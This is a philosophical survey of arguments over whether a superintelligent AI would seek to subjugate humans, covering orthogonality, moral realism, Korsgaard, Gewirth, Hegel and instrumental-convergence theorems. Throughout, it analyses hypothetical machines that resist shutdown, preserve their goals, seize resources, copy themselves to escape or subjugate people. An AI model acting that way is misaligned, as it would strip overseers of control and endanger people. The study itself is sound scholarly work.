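Nick Land, a British philosopher who would welcome AI's taking humanity's place, rejects the orthogonality thesis. He starts from the "Omohundro drives", named after the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, which are subgoals that help with almost any goal, such as self-preservation, efficiency and acquiring resources. In a passage quoted in *Of Machines and Monkeys*, Land claims that these drives "exhaust the domain of real purposes". He thinks nature has only ever produced final goals by exaggerating useful means. He considers intelligence the most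 useful means, so he expects advanced AI to pursue more of it above everything else. Such an AI might rule over humans if that helped it think better, but it would not want to rule as an end in itself.

Land may be right about where goals come from. People presumably like sugar because their ancestors needed the energy, but someone who likes sweet things now wants the taste for its own sake and may choose a sweetener that contains no energy. What began as a means has become a goal. A desire for power could arise in the same way if some process kept rewarding a machine for gaining control over people. Land's account therefore suggests how a machine might come to want control over people, a goal he thinks no advanced AI would keep.

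Land's defenders put more weight on competition. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* concedes that minds with bizarre goals are possible, but disputes that a "dumb" goal would remain stable as the mind kept reflecting. It argues that machines that used their resources to make paperclips would lose to rivals that used everything to become more capable. A machine that ruled humans would have a similar disadvantage, because it would have to feed and guard them.

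But a machine with a long-term goal can build up its abilities first and pursue its goal later. Once it had no serious rivals, it might easily have enough resources to rule over a few billion humans. So competition could make such machines rare without making them impossible.

### Goals that shift as intelligence grows

Jessica Taylor's *The obliqueness thesis* (2024) takes a position between Bostrom's and Land's. She doubts that greater intelligence would lead all minds to the same goals, but she also doubts that goals are independent of intelligence. In her view, a mind does not divide neatly into beliefs, which improve with thought, and values, which stay the same. She guesses intuitively that the relationship is only 3 degrees away from complete convergence, though she says it is unclear what this figure measures.

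One of Taylor's arguments concerns the concepts an agent uses to state its goals. As the agent learns more, it may replace those concepts, and then it has to decide what its old goal means in the new terms. "Paperclip" is a natural category for a mind at about the human level, but perhaps not for one that thinks in terms of fundamental physics. "Ruling over humans" could also be hard to translate. The agent might have to decide whether a digital copy of a person counts as a human, and whether people who do as they please are under its control if it can shape what they want. Taylor knows of no satisfactory way to translate old goals into new concepts, and says she would change her mind on this argument if someone found one.

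She also argues that beliefs and values can trade places. Suppose a machine thinks there is a 20% chance that its subjects will revolt. If uᵣ is the utility of a plan when there is a revolt, and uₙ is its utility when there is none, the plan's expected utility is:

0.2uᵣ + 0.8uₙ

Now suppose that another machine puts the chance of a revolt at one third, but gives outcomes in a revolt only half as much utility. It rates the same plan at:

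⅓ × ½uᵣ + ⅔ × uₙ = ⅚ × (0.2uᵣ + 0.8uₙ)

This machine gives every plan five-sixths of the other machine's score, so the two rank all plans alike. We could not tell from their choices which one thinks a revolt more likely and which one cares more about what happens in it. Taylor thinks values are unlikely to be wholly independent of intelligence, because beliefs change as an agent becomes more intelligent. One could reply that some beliefs change with reflection while others, along with values, do not. She doubts that anyone can separate the two groups so cleanly.

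Taylor's view is also a problem for Armstrong's oracle, which supplies predictions to a separate machine that has the goal. She argues that systems with a simple division between beliefs and values tend to go wrong when they get enough computing power, because some process inside them develops different goals and takes over.

Taylor borrows a distinction between weak and strong forms of the orthogonality thesis from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI. The weak form is that there can be arbitrarily intelligent agents with any kind of goal. The strong form adds that making such an agent involves no difficulty beyond that of working out how to pursue the goal. Taylor's arguments mainly weaken the strong form, though she thinks they cast some doubt on the weak one too.

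She does not claim that superintelligent machines would be good. Wei Dai points out in a comment on *The obliqueness thesis* that the goals people give to AI matter as much as ever unless all superintelligent machines end up with the same values.

Häggström, crediting Armstrong, pictures an AI's goal as a point that moves as the AI reflects. The point could come to rest almost anywhere if the orthogonality thesis is right, but in only one place if every sufficiently intelligent mind must discover and obey one true morality. There might instead be a moderate number of resting places, and ruling over humans might or might not be among them. Designers would then have to find out which initial goals lead to which final ones.

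### From possibility to probability

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible. Although "orthogonal" often means "uncorrelated" in statistics, intelligence and goals may still be correlated in the machines that people actually make. For example, anyone who can write a good chess program can write one that tries to lose, and it would have to calculate just as well. But hardly anyone writes such programs, because people want programs that win.

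Some people argue that there are so many possible goals, and so few that are safe for humans, that a superintelligence would almost certainly be hostile. That would follow if its goal were drawn at random, but Armstrong notes that the specific team that builds the first such machines will have specific methods and goals in mind. The developers may fail to give a machine the goals they intended, or succeed and then realize that they wanted something else. A random draw would also be very unlikely to produce a desire to rule humans, because hardly any of the possible goals are about humans.

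Bostrom thinks it would be easier to give an AI a simple goal, such as counting grains of sand, than human-like values. Ruling over humans is not a simple goal, because the machine would need to recognize humans and tell when it controlled them. A programmer is therefore unlikely to give a machine this goal by accident. But Armstrong expects designers to make early human-level machines as similar to humans as they can, since human minds are the only real model they have. A machine that took its goals from people could also pick up the goal of ruling over them.

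*orthogonality is expensive* summarizes an argument by the writer Beren that fully general ability would take too many resources to build, so real systems will be specialized to some degree. If so, a system's goals may depend on the work people designed it to do.

Armstrong thinks the orthogonality thesis matters to AI designers mainly as a warning that high intelligence does not guarantee good goals. Häggström similarly concludes only that some risk remains unless we can be certain that intelligence would bring good goals. In 2021 he put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI within a century at around 10%, but he based this figure on a book-length case and not on the thesis alone. The figure also isn't an estimate of how likely an AI is to want to rule.

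## Would a fully rational agent see reason not to subjugate others?

The orthogonality thesis concerns skill at reaching goals. An agent that is fully rational in the substantive sense would also respond correctly to reasons for and against the goals themselves. Several philosophers have argued that such an agent, whether human or not, would find reason not to subjugate others. Some appeal to moral truths that a good enough mind would discover. Christine Korsgaard and Alan Gewirth argue that anyone who acts at all is committed to respecting other agents. G. W. F. Hegel describes a master who fails to get what he wanted from mastery.

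### Would the moral truth move a superior mind?

Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. If they are right, one could argue that a superintelligence would leave humans free:

1. There are objective moral truths.
2. A superintelligence would know them.
3. Anyone who judges that she morally ought to do something has some motivation to do it.
4. One of these truths is that subjugating humans is wrong.
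5. So a superintelligence would have some motivation not to subjugate humans.

In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, Dung examines and rejects an argument of this kind from a 2018 work by Häggström. Philosophers call premise 3 moral internalism. Dung cites a 2020 survey in which about 65% of specialists in metaethics accepted or leaned towards realism, while 41% favoured internalism and 45% opposed it. If the same people answered both questions, between 7% and 41% of them hold both views. Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to reject internalism, which would put the figure below the 27% expected if the two views were unrelated.

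One argument for premise 2 compares moral truths with mathematical ones. A machine able to outwit humanity would have to know a lot of mathematics, which nobody learns by observation alone, so presumably it could learn moral truths too. But a mind can catch its mathematical mistakes because they lead to contradictions or to practical failures, such as bridges that fall down. Someone who believes that only his own power matters need not contradict himself or fail at anything practical. A realist can reply that reflection also gives us insight, as when we see that agony is just as bad on a Tuesday as on any other day. But that is a further claim about how minds gain moral knowledge, and it doesn't follow from the machine's skill at mathematics.

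Premise 3 has weaker and stronger versions. Many internalists hold only that moral judgements move people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, and a machine may be neither. Many also allow that other motives can outweigh the moral one. In the earlier example, subjugating the miners produced, on average, 240,000 more paperclips than buying zinc. If the machine's moral motive carried the same weight as 100,000 paperclips, it would still choose to subjugate the miners.

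Dung grants the strongest version of internalism, on which a sincere moral judgement always motivates, but argues that even this gives no protection. An *amoralist* might be a professor of ethics who gives excellent moral advice and feels no pull to follow it. Strong internalists usually accept that such people could exist, but deny that the professor sincerely *judges* that he ought to act morally. He may be using "ought" only to report what other people call right, or he may lack the concept. Either way, he fails to make the judgement because he lacks the motivation, however intelligent he is. Likewise, if a superintelligence declared that killing was wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips, strong internalism would imply only that the declaration was not a genuine moral judgement.

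The argument therefore depends on what it means to "know" the moral truths in premise 2. If it means being able to answer moral questions correctly, a machine's intelligence may well be enough, but premise 3 does not apply to such answers. If it requires making genuine moral judgements, premise 3 applies, but we then need a reason to think that intelligence brings moral motivation with it, and realism alone does not provide one.

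Dung reports Peter Railton's hypothesis that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to morally relevant features depend on each other. Railton supports it partly by citing the cognitive deficits of psychopaths. If he is right, it might be hard to remove a machine's moral sensitivity without damaging its general intelligence. Dung answers that a machine could have the best possible moral understanding and no wish to act on it. This answer is inadequate if Railton's "responding" includes being motivated to act, but his evidence comes from humans, and machines may learn differently. In *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development*, Van Belle (2026) proposes that beings with greater sentience might be more moral, but has low confidence in the idea and offers no empirical evidence for it.

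Dung finds some evidence for the opposite view in reinforcement learning, which trains a system to maximize whatever reward its designers specify. Developers can train a sophisticated system to maximize something as trivial as a game score, and some systems have learned to collect points very competently by moving in circles forever. Dung leaves open whether training with almost any reward could also produce the broad abilities of a superintelligence.

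Premise 4 deserves more attention than it gets. Realism implies that there are moral truths but leaves open what they are. If morality required making people as happy as possible, and people were bad at this, a morally perfect machine might take control of them for their own good. Dung mentions that a morally adequate superintelligence might even cause human extinction because extinction was morally good, and adds that in that case we probably ought not to resist it.

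### Does having ends commit an agent to valuing other agents?

An argument that started from what an AI already cares about would not need to explain why moral knowledge should motivate it. Korsgaard, an American philosopher who follows Immanuel Kant, tries to build such an argument from the nature of choice.

Many philosophers think reason requires us to take the means to our ends, and doubt that it requires anything more. In *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason*, Korsgaard (2008) argues that reason can't require us to take the means unless it also requires some ends. Suppose a ruler intends to guard a captured mine all night, but gets tired at three and goes to bed. If his end is whatever he wants most at the moment, his end is now sleep, and he has taken the right means to it. Korsgaard (1992) makes a similar complaint about Hume in *The Sources of Normativity*. As she reads him, a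 person's reason is his strongest desire, so someone who always acts on that desire can never go wrong. To say that the ruler made a mistake, we have to say that guarding the mine still had authority over him after he stopped wanting to do it.

But that authority might come from the ruler's own decision, whether or not he thinks the end is good. Wallace (2001), in *Normativity, Commitment, Instrumental Reason*, argues against treating every choice as an endorsement. A smoker who thinks she ought to quit may still drive across town to find an open shop, reasoning cleverly about how to reach an end she does not think worth pursuing. *The Self-Sufficiency of Instrumental Reason* defends the simpler view that an agent has an instrumental reason to do whatever would help her get something she wants.

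Finlay (2023), in *Against All Reason?*, doubts that reason requires us to take the means to our ends. Rationalists argue that once we accept one norm of reason that does not depend on desire, we have no principled ground for rejecting others, such as moral norms. Finlay replies that a genuine norm must be one that we can reasonably expect agents to follow and that they could break. He finds no reading of the means-end norm, including Korsgaard's, that meets both conditions.

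Even if Korsgaard is right that some ends are required, a tyrant could think that the glory of his empire is one of them. And the paperclip machine may not need a norm requiring it to take the means to its end. If it reliably carries out whichever plan it expects to yield the most paperclips, it will get the zinc it needs even if nothing requires it to.

Korsgaard also has a more direct argument for morality. On her account, the lower animals act on their desires without paying attention to them, but people can step back from a desire and ask whether it gives them a reason to act. To answer, they need a principle, and if they are free, nothing outside them can impose it. The principle they adopt reflects their *practical identity*, a description under which they value themselves and find their lives worth living, such as being somebody's friend or a member of a nation.

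So far, the argument does not exclude tyrants, since Korsgaard admits that someone could see herself as the steward of her own interests and be an egoist. But Korsgaard also argues that people need some practical identity because they are reflective beings, who cannot act without reasons and cannot have reasons without an identity. They did not choose to be this kind of being and cannot reject it. If they treat anything as a reason, they must therefore value the nature from which all their reasons come. Korsgaard calls this nature "humanity", but the argument seems to apply to any reflective agent, including a machine.

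The argument shows at most that the machine must value its *own* reflective nature. A king who values his crown can understand that a rival king must value his own, and still want to take it from him. Korsgaard accepts this objection. She says consistency can make me admit that your desires are reasons for you but cannot make me share them.

To close the gap, Korsgaard argues that reasons are public. Ludwig Wittgenstein argued that there could be no language that only one person could in principle understand. In Korsgaard's view, this is because meanings are standards that a speaker can fail to meet, and she thinks the same is true of reasons. If I call your name, you cannot hear it as mere noise, and if you walk on, you are ignoring me. Now suppose you are tormenting a stranger, who asks how you would feel in her place. You see that you would resent it as well as dislike it. You would think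 your tormentor had an obligation to stop, simply because you are a person. The stranger is also a person, so you have an obligation to stop.

Suppose a captive miner asks the paperclip machine how it would like to be held captive. The machine could reply that captivity would reduce its output, so it would try to escape. This does not imply that its captor would be obliged to release it. Korsgaard's argument requires the machine to feel resentment, or at least to think that others owe it something, and it may do neither.

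Korsgaard insists the argument never really fails in practice, because anyone who hears the stranger's words as words has already acknowledged that the stranger is someone. But the machine could accept that the miner is someone with reasons of his own and still treat those reasons as facts to plan around, the way a general plans around an enemy's. Most people find it hard to ignore a cry for help, but an egoist would say this is only a deep fact about human psychology. If so, we have no grounds to expect it in a machine with a very different psychology.

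### From "I need" to "I have a right"

Gewirth tries to derive rights from the bare fact of having purposes. His 1978 book on the subject runs to some 380 pages, and White, in *If You Can Understand This Essay, Then You Have Moral Rights*, reports that it has received little attention since 2000. But Kornai (2014), in *Bounding the impact of AGI*, proposes using the argument to make artificial general intelligence (AGI) safe. The main steps, slightly simplified, are:

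1. I act voluntarily for some purpose.
2. This purpose is good, in the sense that I value it.
3. I need freedom and well-being to act for any purpose at all.
4. So my freedom and well-being are necessary goods for me.
5. So I have a right to freedom and well-being.
6. So every agent with purposes has a right to freedom and well-being.

The conclusion would directly rule out subjugation, because Gewirth's "freedom" includes long-term control over one's own behaviour, and Kornai gives imprisonment and enslavement as examples of losing it.

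An AI can reach step 3 without feeling fear or hunger, because whatever its purpose, it needs electricity, working hardware and some freedom from interference. Kornai points out that Gewirth's necessary goods overlap with the drives that Omohundro and Bostrom expect advanced AI to have.

Step 4 is less secure. If another machine could make more paperclips with the same resources, the paperclip machine would have reason to hand over its factory and shut down. It values its own freedom only as long as no better replacement is available. People are not usually like this. A teacher who learns that someone else would teach her class better does not conclude that her own life has stopped mattering.

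The most disputed step in Gewirth's argument is from needing freedom and well-being to having a right to them. If I have a right to something, other people have a duty not to take it from me. Gewirth argues that an agent who denied having this right would be accepting that others may take away its freedom and well-being, while also holding that it must have them. But a chess player may need her queen to win without thinking that her opponent has a duty not to capture it. Similarly, the machine can have reason to stop a person from unplugging it without thinking that the person has a duty to leave it running, just as it can have reason to protect its power line from a storm, which has no duties.

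Gewirth would object that if the machine denies that people have a duty not to unplug it, it must accept that they may unplug it. But this assumes that the machine considers what others may and may not do. It could instead plan entirely around what they are likely to do. Kornai notes that Gewirth argues carefully against people who reject rights altogether. Those arguments may work against a person who claims rights one day and denies them the next, but a machine might never have claimed any.

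Suppose the machine does claim a right. Does step 6 follow? That depends on what kind of right it is:

- *Prudential:* the machine claims the right from its own point of view, because it needs freedom to achieve its purposes. By the same reasoning, the miner must claim a right from *his* point of view. The machine can agree that he must, and keep him captive.
- *Moral:* the machine claims a right that everyone has reason to respect because it is an agent. The miner is an agent too, so he has the same right. But nothing in steps 1 to 4 forces the machine to make so strong a claim.

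Korsgaard lists Gewirth among the philosophers who argue from consistency, and says critics always raise this objection. Both arguments have the same gap, and Gewirth has no theory of public reasons like hers to fill it.

Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2019), in *Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories*, encoded Gewirth's argument in a program that checks proofs and, after some minor fixes, reconstructed it as logically valid. This required a special notion of necessity, borrowed from the logic of words such as "I" and "here". Whoever says "I am here now" says something true, although she could have been somewhere else. Gewirth's steps are supposed to be necessary in this way, as true for each agent who asserts them.

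This result shows that the conclusion follows from the premises and definitions Fuenmayor and Benzmüller gave the program. It does not show that a need gives rise to a right, and the two researchers say they are not trying to defend Gewirth. *Safety without alignment* (2023) welcomes the formal proof and argues that the principle would bind any AGI if we accept the argument, but it describes much of its own proposal as a research plan.

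Even a machine that accepted the conclusion would have to recognize humans as agents before applying it to them. Kornai worries that a machine might class humans as something less, just as people have often declared their opponents subhuman to deny them rights. He also suggests that a loose coalition of AIs might deny having a single "I" from which the argument could begin.

### The master who wants recognition

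Hegel's story in the *Phenomenology of Spirit* (1807) is about a ruler's success rather than his duties. Two self-conscious beings meet, and each wants the other to recognize it as free and independent. They fight, each risking its life to show that it values something above staying alive. If one killed the other, the winner would get no recognition, because the dead cannot give it. Instead, one gives in out of fear and becomes the other's servant.

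The master now has someone who obeys him, but he lacks the recognition he fought for. He wanted it from an independent being, and he sees the servant as dependent, so the servant's opinion counts for little with him. It is as if an author had locked up a critic and made him write a good review. Meanwhile, the servant works on things and sees his own abilities in what he makes, which gives him a sense of independence that the master lacks. Scholars disagree about whether Hegel is describing a relation between two people, a stage in history or a conflict within one mind, but the point about recognition doesn't depend on which reading is right.

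Subjugating people is a bad way to get the kind of recognition that free equals give. The more completely a ruler controls what people say about him, the less he can learn from their praise. If an AI wanted this kind of recognition from humans, it would have a strong reason to leave them free to refuse it.

But many ambitions do not depend on free recognition. The paperclip machine needs zinc, and zinc mined by resentful people is just as useful. A machine whose final goal is to control people succeeds as soon as it controls them, whatever they think of it. A machine that only counted bows and compliments could reach its goal with forced ones. Another might seek the respect of other AIs and subjugate humans to impress them. Hegel's master could likewise have sought recognition from other masters.

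### Refusing to be an agent

Korsgaard and Gewirth both try to derive moral demands from what it is to act. Philosophers call the general strategy *constitutivism*. *Shmagency revisited* (Enoch 2011) describes it as the hope of grounding norms in whatever is constitutive of action and agency.

The best-known objection comes from Enoch's *Agency, shmagency* (2006). Suppose Korsgaard shows that an agent must value reflective nature. Enoch imagines a *shmagent*, which lacks whatever the theory says agents must have but is otherwise as much like an agent as possible. If told that it isn't really acting, it could reply that it doesn't mind, and carry on. Similarly, the rules of chess give a player no reason to move her bishop diagonally unless she has reason to play chess rather than some other game with the same pieces. So constitutivists would have to show that there is a reason to be an agent,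 and they cannot derive it from agency itself without assuming what they set out to prove.

Some constitutivists reply that agency, unlike chess, is inescapable. Anyone who asks whether to be an agent is already looking for reasons, which is something agents do. *The Shmagency Question* (2015) argues that philosophers have considerably overestimated Enoch's objection because both sides have misunderstood where agency's norm gets its authority. According to *Doing Away with the “Shmagency” Objection to Constitutivism*, agents can have real reasons that come from the nature of agency even if nobody has a reason to *be* an agent.

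These replies may succeed for people. A human who says she is only a shmagent is probably bluffing, since she will still weigh reasons when deciding what to have for dinner. But someone could build a machine that was a shmagent. It would be an agent in the thin sense that it acted on its beliefs to achieve its goals, but it could lack the reflective structure that Korsgaard finds in humans. It would compare plans by how many paperclips they produced, without evaluating whether paperclips were a reason to do anything. Even if constitutivists were right about every true agent, this machine could subjugate humans without violating any norm that applied to it.

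On the other hand, a machine might have to be reflective in something like Korsgaard's sense to outwit humanity. Müller and Cannon's general, who must keep asking what the problem is, looks more like her agent than a simple paperclip counter does. If general intelligence does come with this kind of reflection, the machine cannot easily escape her argument by being a shmagent, and the question becomes whether it must treat anyone else's reasons as its own.

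### Irrational, or unwilling?

A sound argument against subjugation might show that a machine would be mistaken to subjugate humans, or that it would not subjugate them. People would be safer only in the second case.

Kornai wants a guarantee that a machine would not subjugate people. He hopes that a proof of Gewirth's principle would bind machines just as geometry prevents any machine, however intelligent it is and whatever it wants, from squaring the circle with ruler and compass. But that construction does not exist, whereas a machine with enough power can enslave people, and a proof would show only that it contradicted itself by doing so. Kornai sees this difficulty. He describes the pain of contradiction as relatively mild, since people live with contradictions all the time, and he quotes Robert Nozick's observation that someone willing to be called irrational can happily keep his old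 beliefs. He hopes that more capable AIs that accepted the principle would restrain the others, but he calls his remarks about this speculative.

If Korsgaard's or Gewirth's argument were sound, a subjugating machine would be irrational in a demanding sense, but it would refrain only if it also cared enough about being consistent. The realist argument could show more, but only if the machine made genuine moral judgements and these outweighed its other motives. Otherwise, like the madman who wants to start a nuclear war, the machine would be doing what it ought not to do, and that fact would not change its behaviour.

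Wright and Sparks (2023), in *Toward Substantive Models of Rational Agency in the Design of Autonomous AI*, instead hold that a machine that does not do what there is good reason to do "isn't really an intelligent machine", however sophisticated it is. Refusing to call the machine intelligent would not make the miners any safer. But Wright and Sparks are mainly recommending that designers build machines that reflect on what ends are worth having. That recommendation makes sense even if intelligence in Bostrom's sense does not guarantee responsiveness to reasons, since designers would then have to build it in.

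Hegel's argument applies to fewer machines but would be more likely to change what they did. If a machine wants free recognition from people, subjugating them is a bad way to get it. The machine can see this without being moral or caring about consistency, because instrumental rationality includes avoiding plans that defeat one's own goals.

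## Is power useful for almost any goal?

A machine with no wish to rule anyone might still find power useful. Money helps people who want to travel and people who want to feed the poor, so we can guess that a stranger would like more of it without knowing how she would spend it. Omohundro argued in 2008 that something similar is true of advanced AI, and Bostrom developed the idea in 2012. Both think we should expect a machine to want to survive, keep its final goal, improve its abilities and acquire resources, even if we don't know what that goal is.

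Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis is that certain instrumental goals would make an agent more likely to succeed across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them.

### What a paperclip-maker would want

If somebody switches the paperclip machine off, it makes no more paperclips. So it has a reason to keep running, even if it doesn't fear death, unless a better paperclip-maker is ready to replace it.

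The machine also has a reason to keep its goal because, as Häggström argued, it would judge any new goal by how many paperclips adopting it would produce. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) gives the extreme case of a switch from maximizing paperclips to minimizing them.

Resources are useful because the machine needs steel, zinc and electricity, and can trade a surplus of one for another. Information helps too, since the machine can't buy zinc from a seller it doesn't know about. Tarsney suggests that many, if not all, of these instrumental goals are forms of power, which he understands as the ability to influence what happens.

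Bostrom allows that some such machines might cooperate with people. One whose goal was to calculate the digits of pi might do best that way, but it would stop cooperating as soon as it expected to calculate more digits by destroying humanity.

### Worth having and worth pursuing

Bostrom's thesis combines two claims that Gallow separates in *Instrumental Divergence*. The first is that power would be valuable to a machine that had it, and the second is that pursuing power would be rational for the machine. The second does not follow from the first. Being a billionaire might help Gallow achieve his goals, but he is not at all likely to try to become one, because he values his time more and would probably fail. Similarly, if a machine's only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible, stopping to develop advanced technology would be irrational because it would delay the milk.

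One might reply that a superintelligence could acquire power with so little downside that doing so would almost always be worthwhile. Gallow answers that a downside is something an agent doesn't want, so this reply assumes something about the machine's desires. His answer is only partly convincing, because a machine that could earn a billion dollars in an afternoon would give up only an afternoon, whatever it wanted. But he is right that for some goals, such as fetching the milk, even an afternoon is a lot to give up.

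Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, asks what it means for an action to *promote* a goal. A natural answer is that the action makes success more likely, which requires an alternative to compare it with. That alternative can't always be doing nothing. Suppose Artie has applied for a job that he will get only if he does nothing more about it. Doing nothing clearly promotes his goal, but it can't make success more likely than doing nothing would. Sharadin thinks the best solution is to name the alternative each time, and say that doing one thing *rather than* another promotes a goal.

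Acquiring extreme resources promotes almost any goal better than acquiring none, but that is no cause for alarm. Similarly, a man is more likely to get whatever he wants by eating people than by eating poison, but this gives us no reason to fear him unless he has nothing else to eat. It would be alarming if extreme resources promoted almost any goal better than *moderate* ones, but Sharadin argues that they don't. He would be no more likely to get a stick of gum from the corner shop with a million dollars than with one dollar. Someone whose goal is to be middle class even has a reason to avoid great wealth.

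A machine whose only goal is to buy gum might well do better to walk into the shop and pay for the gum than to buy the shop. One could object that such a machine would value any increase in certainty, however small, and so might buy the shop to stop it closing early. But buying a shop takes time and can also go wrong.

Sharadin also considers the view that an action promotes a goal by bringing the world closer to what the goal describes. If the goal is to count every grain of sand on a beach, a world with 99% of the grains counted is closer than one with 50%. Amassing resources doesn't increase the number of grains counted, so on this view it doesn't promote the goal. But then buying zinc doesn't promote making paperclips either. Sharadin notes that defenders of the view usually add that raising the chance of success also counts, which again raises the question of what to compare that chance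 with.

The harder case for him is an open-ended goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible, because the machine could always use more steel. He replies that nobody has shown that most goals are open-ended. He adds that even if it is better to have extreme resources than moderate ones, it may not be better to pursue them, because the attempt is harder and may fail disastrously. The second reply doesn't always hold, since in the earlier example seizing the mines was the better bet as long as its chance of success was above 24%. The first reply seems stronger, because it means we have to know something about a machine's goals before we can predict that it will seek great power.

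### A theorem about keeping options open

Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to give convergence a mathematical basis in 2021. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, gives a simplified account of their model. The world has a finite number of states, and the agent's action in each state takes it to a next state. Each state has a reward, and later rewards are discounted at a rate set by a number γ, which is at least 0 and less than 1. The agent follows the policy, or plan for what to do in every state, that earns the highest total reward after discounting.

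Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as how well the agent could do from there, averaged over the different rewards it might have:

Power(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average of [V\*(s) − R(s)]

V\*(s) is the total reward from the best policy starting in state s, and R(s) is the reward for s itself. The formula subtracts R(s) because power concerns what the agent can still affect. The fraction in front stops the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

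Suppose people are about to switch a machine off. If it lets them, it stays off for ever. If it stops them, it starts out making paperclips, and it can either continue for ever or switch permanently to counting sand or calculating pi. Resisting therefore leaves three possible endings open, while complying leaves one. Assume the machine is so patient that only the ending matters. We don't know its goal, so we give each of the four endings a random reward between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The average reward is 1/2 for being off and 3/4 for the best of the other three endings, so on this definition the machine has a power of about 0.75 if it stays on and 0.5 if it doesn't.

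There are 24 ways to assign the rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 to the four endings. Being off gets the highest reward in six of them, and in the other 18 the machine does best by resisting.

The first theorem generalizes this example. Suppose that, once we relabel some states, the agent can do everything from state A that it can do from state B. Then, however we fix the rewards, at least as many ways of shuffling them among the states give A more power as give B more. The second theorem is that moving towards the larger set of options is the best choice at least as often as moving towards the smaller one, provided that the agent has no other way to reach either set. Because being off is a dead end, most goals, in this sense, favour avoiding it.

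Turner and colleagues also conjectured, but did not prove, that very patient agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents.

### What the theorems leave unproved

Thorstad argues that fears of an AI takeover require a much stronger claim than either theorem supports, namely that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue power *to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity*. Most people pursue money to some extent, but few rob banks, and hardly anyone seeks to control the world.

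He points out that the theorems are mainly about avoiding shutdown. That would help explain why a machine with the goal of disempowering people would be hard to stop, but not why it would have that goal. The distinction is less clear for subjugation. If a machine that runs the power grid permanently prevents people from switching it off, it controls them in a way they can neither contest nor escape, even if its only goal is to keep calculating pi. But a machine might instead avoid shutdown by copying itself to a distant computer and leaving people alone.

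The word "power" can also mislead. In Turner and colleagues' sense, an agent with more power is better able to achieve its goals, whatever they are. Thorstad observes that an agent could seek this kind of power to benefit humanity or save the whales.

His next objection is about counting. Suppose engineers replace the off state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that a machine can wander through for ever but never leave. Each state is harmless, such as counting sheep. In the example above, if Dreamland had 97 states and the machine had three other endings, 97% of the ways to shuffle the rewards would put the highest one in Dreamland. Thorstad thinks this leaves defenders of the theorems with two choices:

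- They can accept that most machines would go to Dreamland and stay there. But then the danger has an easy remedy.
- They can say that an intelligent machine would notice that the states in Dreamland are all much alike, and would treat them as it treats being off. But then counting states tells us little about whether it would resist shutdown.

The counting argument has a serious problem because the number of states depends partly on how finely the modeller divides up the world.

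Thorstad also doubts that we can learn much about how an agent will behave by shuffling its rewards. He would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. If we swapped the values he gives to the two outcomes, he would rob her, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have become a robber. Adding blackmail and murder to his options would greatly increase the number of shufflings that favour crime without making him any more likely to commit a crime. The same objection applies to an AI, because its goals come from its training and its capacity to learn, and the shuffling model includes neither.

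Thorstad goes further and suggests that even a superintelligence with imperfect moral learning could reliably conclude that shutting itself down was better than disempowering humanity. This claim is less secure, since a machine might reach that conclusion and not act on it. But it isn't needed for his main point, which is that anyone predicting what a machine will do has to explain how it got its goals.

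### Goals drawn at random

What if we really did know nothing about a machine's goals? Gallow, in *Instrumental Convergence?*, an earlier draft of his paper, imagines a superintelligence called Sia with random desires. He makes three assumptions about them:

- We expect Sia to like every outcome equally well.
- For each outcome, she is as likely to like it more than we expect as to like it less, by any given amount.
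- Learning how much she likes one outcome tells us nothing about how much she likes any other.

It follows that, for any two plans, Sia is as likely to prefer the first as the second. But when she has three or more options, she may be more likely to choose some than others. Gallow finds that if her desires follow a bell curve, she tends to favour plans that leave less to chance. A plan with a certain outcome is as good or bad as that outcome, whereas a gamble's value is an average over many outcomes and usually falls in the middle. The certain plan is therefore more often the best option, and also more often the worst. The effect can be modest. In one example, Sia's probabilities of choosing each of three acts are 38%, 33% and 29%.

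She also tends to favour choices that lead to more choices. Suppose she is offered one prize a day for many days, and taking a prize ends the game. On the first day she will probably wait, because she is likely to prefer one of the many later prizes.

This is not the same as a tendency to survive. Gallow imagines that Sia can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette. If she survives a round, she faces the same choice again. Most of the plans open to her begin with roulette, so if she picks a whole plan at the start and sticks to it, she is much more likely to play than to take the safe option. Wiping out humanity would not necessarily give her more choices either, since other people create many of the decisions an agent has to make.

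A commenter on the draft objected that most random goals would give Sia a use for more control over the future, so she would usually begin by gathering technology and resources. Gallow replied that there are two competing biases. Sia is more likely to take an early step that leads to more choices later, because more of her plans include it. But she is less likely to choose those plans, because they leave more to chance. He had no idea which bias was stronger. The commenter answered that comparing plans one at a time obscures how many of them share a first step. In an invented example, Sia is equally likely to prefer any of ten plans, and nine of them begin with improving her technology. There is then a 90% chance that her favourite begins that way.

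The commenter then described a case meant to avoid both biases. In it, better technology gives the machine no extra actions but makes each change it can bring about ten times larger. Under Gallow's third assumption, how much the machine likes one outcome is no guide to how much it likes similar ones, so a larger change leads to a different outcome but not, on average, a better one. That assumption fails for most goals that people can describe. A machine that prefers 1,000 paperclips to 900 will probably like 1,100 even more, so it has a use for larger changes. Assuming completely random desires may therefore make power look less useful than it would be to an agent with an ordinary goal.

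### Would a rational machine protect its goal?

Gallow considers goal preservation the most plausible item on Bostrom's list. Suppose Sia can keep her desires and then choose A or B, or change them in a way that will make her choose B. The three possible results are that she keeps her desires and gets A, keeps them and gets B, or changes them and gets B. If each is equally likely to be the one she likes best, she will keep her desires in two cases out of three.

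In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) deny that instrumental rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals. They argue that an agent that abandons a goal does not thereby fail to take the means to a goal it has. If the paperclip machine stops caring about paperclips at noon, it has no such goal to neglect after that. This fits Broome's wide reading of the means-end requirement, which an agent can satisfy by giving up the end.

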